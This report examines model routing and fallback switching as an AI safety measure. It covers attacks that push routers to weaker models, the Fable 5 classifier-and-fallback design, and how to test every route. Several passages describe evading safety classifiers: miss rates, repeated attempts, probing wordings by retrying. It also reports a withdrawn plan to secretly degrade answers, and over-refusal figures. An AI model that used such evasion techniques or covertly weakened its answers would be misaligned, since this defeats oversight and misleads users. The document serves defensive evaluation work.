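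Even a low false alarm rate could block many ordinary requests. The paper gives the classifier's average rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. In a separate test on 11,421 complex but ordinary questions, the classifier wrongly flagged about 4%, or some 450 questions. At that rate, a product with a million such requests a day would turn away 40,000 of them to stop an attack that may be rare. The developer could send flagged requests to the safest route instead of blocking them, but that would give people who want the expensive model a reason to trigger the alarm.

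When attackers knew the classifier's internal workings and adapted to it, 26–32% of their attacks still succeeded. The training and test examples came from the same three attack methods, so the near-perfect detection may not extend to other methods. The published attack success rates under RerouteGuard are for requests pushed towards the stronger model, so anyone who wants to use it to protect safety would have to repeat the tests with harmful requests pushed towards the weaker one.

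### Adversa AI's claim about GPT-5

In August 2025 the security company Adversa AI announced that it had found such an attack on ChatGPT. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the announcement, putting a short everyday phrase before a harmful request was enough to get a harmful answer. Adversa concluded that the phrase had made OpenAI's router choose a cheaper, faster and less secure model.

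An outsider can see the answer but can only infer which model wrote it. The same model might have reasoned less, or the phrase might have worked as an ordinary jailbreak. Models also vary between attempts, so a single success after a refusal is weak evidence. To separate these explanations, a tester would need OpenAI's routing logs, or at least many trials of the same wording on each GPT-5 model individually.

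The inference is still plausible, because a user's wording could affect the GPT-5 router's choice. Shafran and colleagues also tried plain-language instructions that asked the open-source routers for the stronger model. With the matrix factorisation router, these instructions sent every maths problem that would have gone to the stronger model to the weaker one. Everyday language can therefore cause a downgrade in at least one router, although here the attacker intended the opposite.

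OpenAI does not appear to have publicly confirmed or disputed Adversa's diagnosis, and no independent team appears to have reproduced it. Zhang and colleagues repeat the claim as an example of a real attack, but they cite only Adversa and ran their own experiments on other routers. Adversa also sells security testing, which gives it an interest in dramatic findings. Outsiders can no longer settle the matter by repeating the test because OpenAI has replaced the 2025 router. The claim is best treated as an unconfirmed report of a plausible weakness.

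### Is a router safer than the best single model?

A developer could also build a router for safety, by sending each request to the model least likely to give a harmful answer. Whether this works depends on the baseline, and the obvious one is using the safest single model for every request. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) showed that the usual way of making this comparison can reverse the result.

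The researchers used published results from HELM Safety, a public set of safety tests, covering 44 models and 393 harmful behaviours in seven categories. Two AI judges had graded the answers, and an answer counted as harmful if either judge flagged it. The researchers drew random groups from the 44 models, built a router for each group, and tested it on categories of request they had not used to build it.

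If researchers choose the best single model by its results on the test requests, they use information that no developer has before release. The more models they can choose from, the more likely it is that one happens to do very well on those requests. The router doesn't have this advantage, because it must make its choices without knowing the results. Bhatti and Vaddina therefore also chose a single model using only the training categories, which a developer could do.

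Their results for groups of five models, averaged over 200 groups, show how much this matters:

| Policy | Share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Single model chosen on the test data | 0.0654 | 65 |
| Router | 0.1386 | 139 |
| Single model chosen in advance | 0.1622 | 162 |

The gap between the two single models is the selection cost:

selection cost = 0.1622 − 0.0654 = 0.0968

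The router gave 73 more harmful answers per 1,000 requests than the model chosen in hindsight (a difference of 0.0732), but about 24 fewer than the model a developer could have chosen in advance (0.0236). With all 44 models available, the hindsight comparison is uninformative because some model always had a perfect score on the test categories. The hindsight figure was therefore exactly zero, which no router could have beaten. On the full set, even the safest model gave harmful answers 3.3% of the time.

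The selection cost depends heavily on how the researchers divide the requests. With a random split, every category can appear in both the training and the test data, and the selection cost was between 0.003 and 0.030, depending on the number of models. It rose to between 0.045 and 0.113 when the researchers kept whole categories out of the training data. The model that is safest on the categories a developer has tested may therefore not be especially safe on a new one. This is a problem for choosing a fallback model as well as for evaluating a router, because users will make requests that the testers didn't think of.

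### Routers that settle on one model

The router's advantage of 24 harmful answers per 1,000 mostly did not come from routing. Bhatti and Vaddina gave each model i a score for each request, and the router picked the model with the lowest score:

score = λ × predicted harm on this request + (1 − λ) × average predicted harm

The router uses only its prediction for the particular request when λ = 1, and chooses the same model every time when λ = 0. The researchers used the training data to set λ. It was always zero for groups of three, five and 44 models, and zero in four out of five rounds for pairs.

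When the test categories were new, the router used more than one model for a batch of requests in only 0.5% of pairs and never in larger groups. In 82–91% of cases it sent every request to the model the developer would have chosen in advance, so the median difference between routing and always using that model was zero. The average gain came from the router occasionally choosing a better single model.

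Routing did work when the test requests came from familiar categories. The router then used several models in 59–100% of cases and beat even the single model chosen in hindsight. A company whose users ask about the same few subjects might therefore benefit from a router. But a safety measure that works only on familiar kinds of attack gives little protection against an attacker looking for new ones.

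These numbers have serious limits. Copyright requests make up 100 of the 393 behaviours, and without them the extra cost of unfamiliar categories for pairs of models falls from 0.041 to 0.011. For all 44 models, the selection cost is 0.113 when either judge can flag an answer, but only 0.012 when the GPT judge decides alone. On three of the seven collections of safety tests studied, the effect passed the statistical test specified in advance, but it was large only on the HELM data described here. A model chosen in hindsight can never do worse than one chosen in advance, so the direction of the error is certain, but its size in another product could be close to zero.

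Of the 44 models, the one that gave the fewest harmful answers refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. A developer who chose a fallback by its harm score alone would also get a lot of over-refusal.

Routers can do even less to protect agents, which may encounter an attack only after the router has chosen a model. For example, an agent may open an email or web page containing a malicious instruction ten minutes into a task. Bhatti and Vaddina estimated that a perfect router would reduce successful attacks by at most two percentage points on AgentDojo, a test of agents that read such material. However, one model in that test was already close to perfect, which left little room for improvement. A pool of models with different weaknesses might show a larger benefit.

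### How the choice of fallback changed the result

The same paper includes an experiment on agents with a fallback, using a different dataset in which agents load add-on instructions, called skills, that someone has tampered with to steal information. The attack succeeded 0.4% of the time when the agent remarked on the suspicious content and 63% of the time when it did not. This suggests an obvious safeguard, handing the task to a fallback model whenever the first model makes no such remark.

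Bhatti and Vaddina estimated how this would work by combining recorded runs of the individual models. The fallback would have handled 94–98% of the tasks, because two of the models never remarked on an attack and a third did so in only 2 of 420 runs.

The researchers then considered an attacker who knows which model comes first and picks the wording that this model is least likely to recognize. On GPT-5.4, this reduced the recognition rate from 22.6% to 3.0%. Yet the estimated harm from the whole system fell by 4.9 to 10.6 percentage points, because one possible fallback, Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted nearly all of the wordings available to the attacker. Without that model among the fallbacks, the same attack raised the estimated harm by 2.3 to 8.9 points.

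Nobody ran the combined system. The estimate assumes that the first model's silence is apparent before it does anything harmful, and that the fallback can start the task afresh. A real agent might already have sent the stolen file by then, or left half-finished work for the fallback to continue. The attacker also had only a handful of existing wordings to choose from, but a determined attacker could write new ones aimed at the fallback.

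## Switching to another model as a safety measure

Bhatti and Vaddina could only estimate how well a switch to a fallback model would work as a safeguard. Anthropic put such a switch into a public product on 9 June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5. It gave a small group of vetted partners the same underlying model, with some safeguards removed, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that models of this class could make cyberattacks much easier and cheaper, and that well-resourced attackers might use them for dangerous biological research. It wanted the public to have the model's other abilities, so it had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer requests on the risky topics.

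### How Fable 5 hands over a request

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two checks on requests about hacking. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines it, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the request. The second check presumably takes more compute, so it makes sense to run it only on flagged conversations, but this means that requests the probe misses never reach it.

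At launch, the switch covered cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model). Anthropic also kept an older set of classifiers that block a narrow range of requests about chemical and biological weapons outright. The switch was meant for the much larger set of ambiguous requests, which might come from either a vaccine researcher or an attacker.

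What happens to a flagged request depends on the interface. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers and the user sees a notice. Through the API, the business receives a refusal that gives the category of reason, unless it has chosen a fallback model. Some other interfaces always switch models, and this cannot be turned off. Testing only the app therefore misses at least one route.

The big advantage of switching models over refusing is that false alarms do less harm. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. A wider margin catches more dangerous requests but also more innocent ones. If every false alarm ended in a refusal, users would soon leave. With a fallback, a programmer whose debugging question looks like hacking still gets a good answer from Opus 4.8. Anthropic made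 the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model.

The company reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most of those were probably false alarms, and Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Suppose that one session in 1,000 is harmful, that the classifiers catch every harmful session, and that 50 sessions in 1,000 trigger a switch. Then 49 of those 50 are harmless. The fallback still needs its own tests, because in this example one in 50 of the sessions that reach it is harmful, which is 20 times the overall rate.

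The rate also varies enormously with what people are doing. Anthropic's system card gives figures for several kinds of use besides ordinary sessions:

| Kind of use | How often the safeguards triggered |
|---|---|
| Running a simulated vending-machine business (Vending-Bench) | Never |
| Ordinary sessions, early data | Under 5% of sessions |
| Coding tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 20.9% of trials |
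| Simulated users trying to misuse the model | Over half of conversations |
| Attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 99.3% of episodes |

A software company could easily find that Opus 4.8 does a fifth of its work, even though Anthropic's average is accurate.

### Does the switch remove the added danger?

Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no uplift in hacking over Opus 4.8. It argues that the classifiers fired consistently in all its cyber tests, that Opus 4.8 takes over when they fire, and that Fable 5 therefore performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks. For that reason the system card gives cyber scores for Mythos 5, with the safeguards off, but none for Fable 5. How much rests on this argument depends on the gap between the two models:

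| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Find a flaw and use it to write to memory, or better (OSS-Fuzz) | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Steps towards a Chrome exploit, out of 16 (ExploitBench) | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| Build a working Firefox exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 are about equally good at reproducing known flaws, but Mythos 5 is far better at turning a flaw into a working attack. In the Firefox test, each model received 50 categories of crash and had five attempts at each. An attempt succeeded if the model wrote an exploit that read a secret and copied it to another folder. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 22. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so the absolute figures overstate what either model could do to a real user. An attacker who got past the classifiers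 would still gain the tenfold difference.

On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes and missed three, or 0.7%. Let m be the share of attempts that the classifiers miss. If missed attempts succeed as often as Mythos 5 does and all the others succeed as often as Opus 4.8 does, the success rate on the Firefox task is:

success rate = (1 − m) × 8.8% + m × 88.4%

With a miss rate m of 0.7%, the success rate is 9.4%, barely above that of Opus 4.8 alone. The classifiers would have to miss about 11% of attempts for Fable 5 to have double the success rate of its fallback. This estimate applies a miss rate from one test to the results of another, but it suggests that Anthropic is right about the average attempt by someone who isn't trying to evade the classifiers.

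Attackers, however, can try repeatedly. At a miss rate of 0.7%, 100 independent attempts would have about a 52% chance of getting at least one past the classifiers. Repetition would help much less if the three misses all came from one unusual task, as they may have. On the other hand, Anthropic's cyber evaluations didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards, and the British AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. An attacker who finds a reliable method can use Mythos 5's abilities for as long as the method works, even if the average miss rate is low.

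### Work done before the switch

The classifiers flagged the ExploitBench episodes after 27 turns on average, out of a maximum of 300. A turn is one step in which the model writes something or uses a tool. By then, a capable model could have read the relevant code, compared the flawed version with the corrected one and worked out how an attack might go, which might be the hardest part of the job.

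Anthropic has some evidence that these early turns are worth little. In tests for the launch announcement, it ran Fable 5 in a mode that stops at a flagged request instead of passing it to Opus 4.8, and reported that Fable 5 made no progress on the cyber tasks. But these tests give credit for results such as crashing a program or taking control of its memory, and none for a good plan, even though a weaker model could use one.

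When Opus 4.8 takes over in the middle of a task, it can receive the conversation so far, including Fable 5's work. Jones and colleagues found that a weak model could do much better with a strong model's help, although their pairs of Claude models gained little. To rule out such a gain, Anthropic would need to run complete hacking tasks with the fallback on and compare the results with those of Opus 4.8 working alone from the start. Tests of Mythos 5 without safeguards can't rule out this gain, and neither can tests that end at the first flag.

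The coding benchmark provides weak evidence about the effect of switching models mid-task. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, and Fable 5, which switched to Opus 4.8 in about a fifth of its trials, scored 84.3%. If each trial had matched the average score of the model that finished it, Fable 5 would have scored about 86.9%. So Opus 4.8 did not seem to benefit from the work it inherited, and the switch may even have disrupted some tasks. However, the gap is small enough to be due to chance, and the tasks that triggered a switch may have been harder than the rest. Ordinary coding is also a weak guide to hacking, where planning an attack may matter more.

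### What counts as no uplift

Even if the switch works perfectly, it leaves the product about as dangerous as Opus 4.8 on the topics that trigger it. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to get models to complete short offensive cyber tasks, and it succeeded on 5% of them with Fable 5 and 57% with Opus 4.8. Whenever Fable 5's safeguards blocked the attacker, it rewound or restarted the conversation. In the app, a blocked user with the same goal would instead be passed to Opus 4.8. The 5% figure is therefore much better evidence of how hard it is to get help from Fable 5 than of how hard it is to get help from the product.

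Anthropic can reply that most of the tasks were simple and that anyone could have used Opus 4.8 instead. This is a reasonable defence of the release, because a person who asks Fable 5 for attack code and receives an answer from Opus 4.8 is no better off than if they had asked Opus 4.8 directly.

The defence depends on Opus 4.8 being publicly available. If Anthropic stopped offering it directly but kept it as a fallback, Fable 5 would give people access to a model they couldn't otherwise use. The comparison also assumes that the risk from Opus 4.8 is acceptable. A developer that only compared each new model with the previous one could approve many small increases in risk without checking whether the total had become too large. Relative uplift is a good way to decide whether a release increases risk, but developers also need an absolute limit on total risk.

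### Testing Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 together

Anthropic did run one test of the combined system on attempted misuse. A version of Opus 4.8 trained to help with anything acted as a user and tried to get harmful help from Fable 5, with the production classifiers and the switch to the ordinary Opus 4.8 in place. It ran about 440 investigations of up to 50 actions each. The ordinary Opus 4.8 took over in more than half of the conversations, and the combined system appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 on its own.

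This is close to the test a routed product needs, because it measures the answers people would get. The result is encouraging and slightly surprising, since the model that did worse alone handled much of the work. The switch may have disrupted attacks that build up gradually, or Fable 5 may have handled the remaining conversations better. Separate scores for the conversations that switched and those that didn't would help explain the result. Anthropic describes the exercise as lightweight, and one simulated attacker is a poor substitute for a range of human ones.

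Switching to another model makes little difference outside the topics that trigger the switch. Anthropic sent the models harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, without a system prompt. Fable 5 gave a harmless answer 96.9% of the time, Mythos 5 97.1% and Opus 4.8 97.5%. The difference between the first two is within the margin of error, so the added classifiers made no measurable difference overall. They weren't designed to catch requests about self-harm, for example. On that topic, the new model did worse in some respects than its predecessors, and Anthropic relied largely on a changed system prompt.

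In the same round of tests, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests. That figure counts refusals, so it presumably leaves out harmless requests that Opus 4.8 answered after a switch. A biologist whose questions keep going to a weaker model may care more about these switches than about refusals, and developers should report both rates.

### Hidden limits on AI development work

Anthropic wanted to stop people using Fable 5 for certain work on building advanced AI models, such as designing specialised chips or the systems that train large models. It originally planned to handle these requests differently from those on other topics, by making Fable 5's answers worse without telling the user, rather than refusing or switching to another model.

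*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the original wording of the system card. The methods included rewriting the prompt, steering vectors (which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction) and a small trained add-on to the model. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The company was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who were building equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it worried most about people willing to break the terms. Secrecy is attractive here because evaders who see a block know that their attempt failed and can reword the request until one gets through. Someone who gets a mediocre answer may instead conclude that the model isn't very good at the task.

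The policy drew fierce criticism, some of it from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research while sabotaging others who tried. Goldman also reported the more basic complaint that a tool should either do what the user asks or make clear that it won't.

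Anthropic backed down within a day. A spokesperson apologised on 10 June, telling Goldman that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff", and by 11 June it had revised the system card. Requests of this kind now trigger a visible switch to an Opus model. The company warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

The critics had the better case. When degradation is hidden, every false alarm gives the user a bad answer that they have no reason to distrust or report. Hiding it also undermines testing, because an outsider who gets a poor result can't tell whether the model is weak or the developer has weakened it. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* makes the broader point that training a model to behave a certain way doesn't guarantee that it will behave that way once the developer can alter it during use. Anthropic had created and hidden what counts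 as a second route, with the same model but different settings.

The methods were also unpredictable. Anthropic disclosed that early prototypes had caused apparent distress and repeated failures in the model's reasoning. It reported that the launched version caused no increase in apparent distress, but this doesn't show whether the reasoning failures had also stopped. Switching to Opus 4.8, by contrast, gives users a model whose behaviour Anthropic and its customers have already tested.

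Outside testers still had problems when switching was visible. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic had begun keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days. But testers who can see switches can at least count them and report two scores.

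### The withdrawal in June 2026

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* also attributes the dispute to a possible jailbreak, but notes Anthropic's claim that nobody had shown it evidence of a broad one. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* identifies the Commerce Department as the source of the order. The general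 cause seems clear, but the details of what Amazon found come from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from playing them down.

Anthropic again based its defence on relative uplift. It tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the researchers had got past the classifiers but obtained nothing that required a model as strong as Mythos 5, and had reached only the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that Anthropic also blocks.

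The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and might refuse, but the new classifier alone does not keep this information from the user. The classifier makes sense as a way to widen the safety margin around Fable 5's more dangerous abilities, but it also caused more false alarms for programmers during routine coding and debugging.

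According to Anthropic, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. Under the draft, a jailbreak's score depends on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on added ability. The government had no such scale when it had to decide whether a single report justified closing access to a product worldwide.

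### Different fallbacks for different dangers

In August 2026 Anthropic loosened the biology classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's own tests. Fable 5 can now usually help someone interpret lab results or understand their symptoms, but many requests about virology, toxicology and drug design still go to another model.

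With an 85% cut, about 85 of every 100 biology requests that used to reach the fallback now stay with Fable 5. A change of this size alters the product's risk even though neither model has changed. Anthropic would have to repeat its tests with dangerous biology requests to find out whether any of them now stay with Fable 5 too.

By the autumn, Anthropic had also stopped using one fallback for every topic. Its help pages, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and its counterpart for Anthropic's Opus models, describe these arrangements:

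| Model the user picked | Offensive hacking | Risky biology | Building advanced AI | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch | No switch | Blocked |

Under the original system card, Anthropic sent flagged requests to the most recent Opus model. Each new Opus release would therefore have made the fallback more capable, including at hacking. Anthropic now uses the older Opus 4.8 for flagged hacking requests and the newer Opus 5 for flagged biology requests. It judges Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 of the long biology research projects that could lead to serious harm. Choosing a fallback separately for each danger is sensible, because the same model may not be the best choice for all of them.

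Switching also means that one conversation can involve several models. After a switch, the app stays on the fallback model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. Someone who asks Fable 5.1 about a virus may continue with Opus 5, and a later question about malware could move the conversation to Opus 4.8. A test that sends only one question per conversation would never produce this sequence of three models.

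The fallback Opus models have their own classifiers, and if one of them also blocks the request, the user has to edit the message and try again. People with a legitimate need can apply to a verification programme for cybersecurity or life sciences. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. If users switch back to Fable 5 without editing the original message, it may trigger the classifiers again because it is still in the model's context.

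Letting users edit and retry a blocked request is convenient for innocent users, but it also helps attackers find out which wording works. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer begins, partly to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does this for biology, distillation and AI development, where it has the fewest false alarms. Hacking requests blocked at that stage are free, so an attacker can test wordings on the cyber classifiers without paying for attempts blocked that early.

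### OpenAI's switch for hacking requests

OpenAI had introduced a similar safeguard a few months earlier, switching from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity at launch. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model reached that level but couldn't rule it out. It also trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords.

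Some users may have found the switch hard to spot at first. In *Ask HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, one user complained in February that Codex had become slower and seemed different during the day, then found GPT-5.2 named in the software's logs. One post can't establish why the model changed or how often this happened to others, but OpenAI did write that it was still refining its in-product notices. By April, users saw a notice and could report a mistaken switch, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a software developer's guide (Vaughan, 2026).

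OpenAI handles suspicious activity differently for businesses that use its newer cybersecurity models through the API. *Cybersecurity checks* explains that OpenAI may temporarily limit access to the model while it reviews the activity. This avoids passing suspicious work to a second model, but a security team could lose its tool while defending a network. A fallback prevents that interruption, but it also lets a possible attacker keep working.

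### Sending people in distress to a stronger model

In September 2025 OpenAI began switching in the opposite direction. If a ChatGPT conversation showed signs of acute distress, a reasoning model could take over from the faster one. A weaker model offers no protection against harms that require no expertise, including harm to a user in crisis. The fallback has to be better at recognising and responding to a crisis, and OpenAI expected a model that spends longer on its answer to do this more reliably.

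Errors also have different consequences in the two systems. When Anthropic's classifiers miss a request for attack code, the most capable model answers it. If OpenAI's detector misses a person in distress, the ordinary model answers, so the person is no worse off than if the switch didn't exist. A false alarm gives a Fable 5 user a somewhat worse answer, while a ChatGPT user mainly has to wait longer. OpenAI could therefore set its detector to react to fairly weak signs, although some people will resent a change of model in the middle of a personal conversation.

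That October, OpenAI reported that an update to ChatGPT's default model had reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. This figure compares two versions of the same model, so it doesn't show how well the switch worked. To measure the benefit of switching, OpenAI would have to give the same conversations to the default model and the reasoning model, and count how many people in distress the detector missed.

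The improvement did weaken the case for switching. The detector will always miss some people, so the default model has to handle a crisis well on its own, and the better it does so, the less a second model can add. OpenAI used roughly this argument in December 2025, when it stopped switching free and Go users. Anthropic can't use this argument to remove its own switch, because each improvement in Fable 5's hacking ability increases the harm a missed request could do.

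## Listing and testing every route

Anthropic chose its fallbacks for stated purposes and describes them in its help pages. Many businesses have no such list for their own products, because different people added backups and cheaper models at different times. A developer who wants to test every route has to find the routes first. The job has five steps:

1. List every model that can answer, including backups, older versions, compressed copies and copies on other companies' servers.
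2. Record the system prompt, safety classifiers, tools and settings that each model runs with.
3. Record what triggers each switch.
4. Test each route directly, by sending requests straight to its model with exactly those settings.
5. Test the whole system through its normal entrance, and log which model wrote each answer.

### Making the list

Each entry in this list needs the model's exact version and host, because the name alone is too vague. A compressed copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to cut running costs, often keeps the original's name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also lists further training and a new system prompt among the changes a deployed model can undergo.

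A list of models can also miss a backup that software picks at run time. Sample code in Zuplo's *Cookbook* picks the first active model in the list of those available from Anthropic, so the backup could change whenever somebody activates or retires a model. The list of routes to test should include any such rule and every model it could pick.

The fallback may also run with different settings from the primary model. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows how a business can give the fallback its own answer length, speed and reasoning settings. The sample configuration turns off extended reasoning for the fallback, Opus 4.8. A business that used this configuration but tested Opus 4.8 with reasoning on would not have tested the route it deployed.

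Triggers are easy to overlook because they can depend on small pieces of code. Anthropic's API has no account-wide setting for automatic fallback, so each request must ask for it. Bricken and colleagues warn that the code for retry buttons and follow-ups to tool calls often builds its own requests and omits the fallback option. A user whose question went to Opus 4.8 the first time might press "retry" and get a refusal. In June 2026, automatic fallback was missing on Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry.

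The list goes out of date even if the developer changes nothing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints (addresses where software sends requests to a model) over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on openly available models. Some may have been false alarms, since the researchers couldn't inspect the hosts' systems, but one host, Nebius AI, told them it makes changes regularly. Each entry should carry the date of its last test.

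### How much a system prompt can matter

Anthropic ran simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, and counted how often the model responded appropriately throughout. It tested the models with no system prompt, as an API customer might use them, and with the prompt from claude.ai, its consumer app:

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
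| Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |

Without a prompt, Fable 5 scored below the 70% of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, though the margins of error overlap. Anthropic's reviewers found that the new model more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, a practice clinicians dispute, and gave users diagnoses they hadn't mentioned. Anthropic rewrote the claude.ai prompt before launch, which largely fixed these problems but did less to stop the model from describing self-harm as an effective way to cope.

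An API customer who writes no safety instructions gets something close to the 58% route. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards where users may be in distress, but each developer has to write and test them. The 96% result comes from a test of a different product, so it doesn't show how a customer's own wellbeing app would perform. For example, the claude.ai prompt directs people with eating disorders to a working helpline, while the model on its own may still recommend one that has closed.

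Copying the prompt to every model isn't safe either. In long conversations about child safety, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 92% of the time without a prompt and only 85% of the time on claude.ai. The prompt also raised Fable 5's refusals of harmless requests from 0.01% to 0.49%, which is still low. Developers need to test each model with its prompt and repeat the test when either changes. Anthropic updates its prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from its models, and calls its Fable 5 results a snapshot from early June 2026.

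### Testing the parts and the whole

Direct tests help a developer find which part of a system is weak. Anthropic ran its safety tests for agents on Mythos 5 alone, because classifiers and switching would have obscured the model's own behaviour. As a coding agent, Mythos 5 refused 90% of malicious requests, compared with 95% for Opus 4.8. But a Fable 5 user gets a mixture of the two models plus classifiers, and only a test of the whole system can measure the result.

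The log for such a test has to record which model answered, since it may not be the one the application requested. Anthropic's API marks the response where a switch happens, but later turns in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback without a marker. If a ten-turn conversation switches at turn three and stays on the fallback, a tester counting markers would find one fallback answer instead of eight. Bricken and colleagues recommend using the usage record instead, which lists every model that worked on an answer.

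Comparing the two kinds of test can reveal mistakes in the list. In the earlier worked example, where 80% of harmful requests went to the fallback, the whole system is expected to fail 16.2% of the time. If testers measure 25%, the list may be missing a route, or the fallback may do worse in conversations that another model began.

### A matrix of 24 routes

Suppose a company sells an assistant in its own app, as a help desk for other firms' websites, and to developers through an API. The assistant uses four models and three system prompt settings (one of which is no prompt), and tools can be on or off. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible routes.

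The primary model runs in all six combinations of prompt and tools. So does an older model that answers flagged requests. App users who reach their usage limit get a small model without tools. During an outage, a gateway sends help-desk questions to another company's model, but drops the system prompt and the tools. The product therefore has 14 reachable routes, and the other 10 combinations never occur:

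| Model | App prompt | Help-desk prompt | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Tools on: full suite; off: short suite | Tools on: full suite; off: short suite | Tools on: full suite; off: short suite |
| Older model, for flagged requests | Tools on: full suite; off: short suite | Tools on: full suite; off: short suite | Tools on: full suite; off: short suite |
| Small model, after the usage limit | Tools on: unreachable; off: full suite | Unreachable | Unreachable |
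| Other company's model, in outages | Unreachable | Unreachable | Tools on: unreachable; off: full suite |

Eight routes get the full adversarial test suite and six get a shorter version. The small model and the other company's model need the full suite because the testers have no results for a similar route. For the other two models, the testers run the full suite with tools on, where more can go wrong, and the shorter version with tools off to check that the results are similar. If the results differ much, the tools-off route gets the full suite too.

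If the full suite has 2,000 attempts and the short one has 200, the plan takes 17,200 attempts instead of 48,000. The short suite could easily miss a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, though it would almost certainly detect a rise to 20%.

Testers have to check any claim that a combination is unreachable. Someone who filled in this table from the design documents would probably have put the other company's model under the help-desk prompt, as the designers intended. Testers could learn that it runs without a prompt only from a log of a real or forced outage. The developer should also have the router block the ten unused combinations, so that a later change of settings can't open one without anyone noticing.

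### Testing the switch itself

The matrix covers each route as if the conversation started there. Users can also move between routes partway through a conversation, and some failures happen only then.

Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a model that takes over a conversation drifts towards the style of the model that began it, and that the effect was still present six turns later. The study didn't test safety, but a fallback might also pick up the earlier model's caution or its habit of giving too much detail. Testers should therefore make the same harmful requests in conversations that the primary model began and in conversations that the fallback handled from the start. If the fallback gives more harmful answers in the conversations that the primary model began, the hand-over is the likely cause.

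Interrupted answers need their own test, because the fallback may continue from the partial text. Attackers have used half-written answers as jailbreaks, because a model may carry on with an answer that is already started. Even businesses that handle the switch themselves can send Opus 4.8 the unfinished answer to complete. Anthropic normally doesn't allow this, so an ordinary direct test of Opus 4.8 can't cover it. Testers should interrupt answers at several points and compare the results with those from a fresh start. They should also interrupt tool calls, since half a tool call can break the next request.

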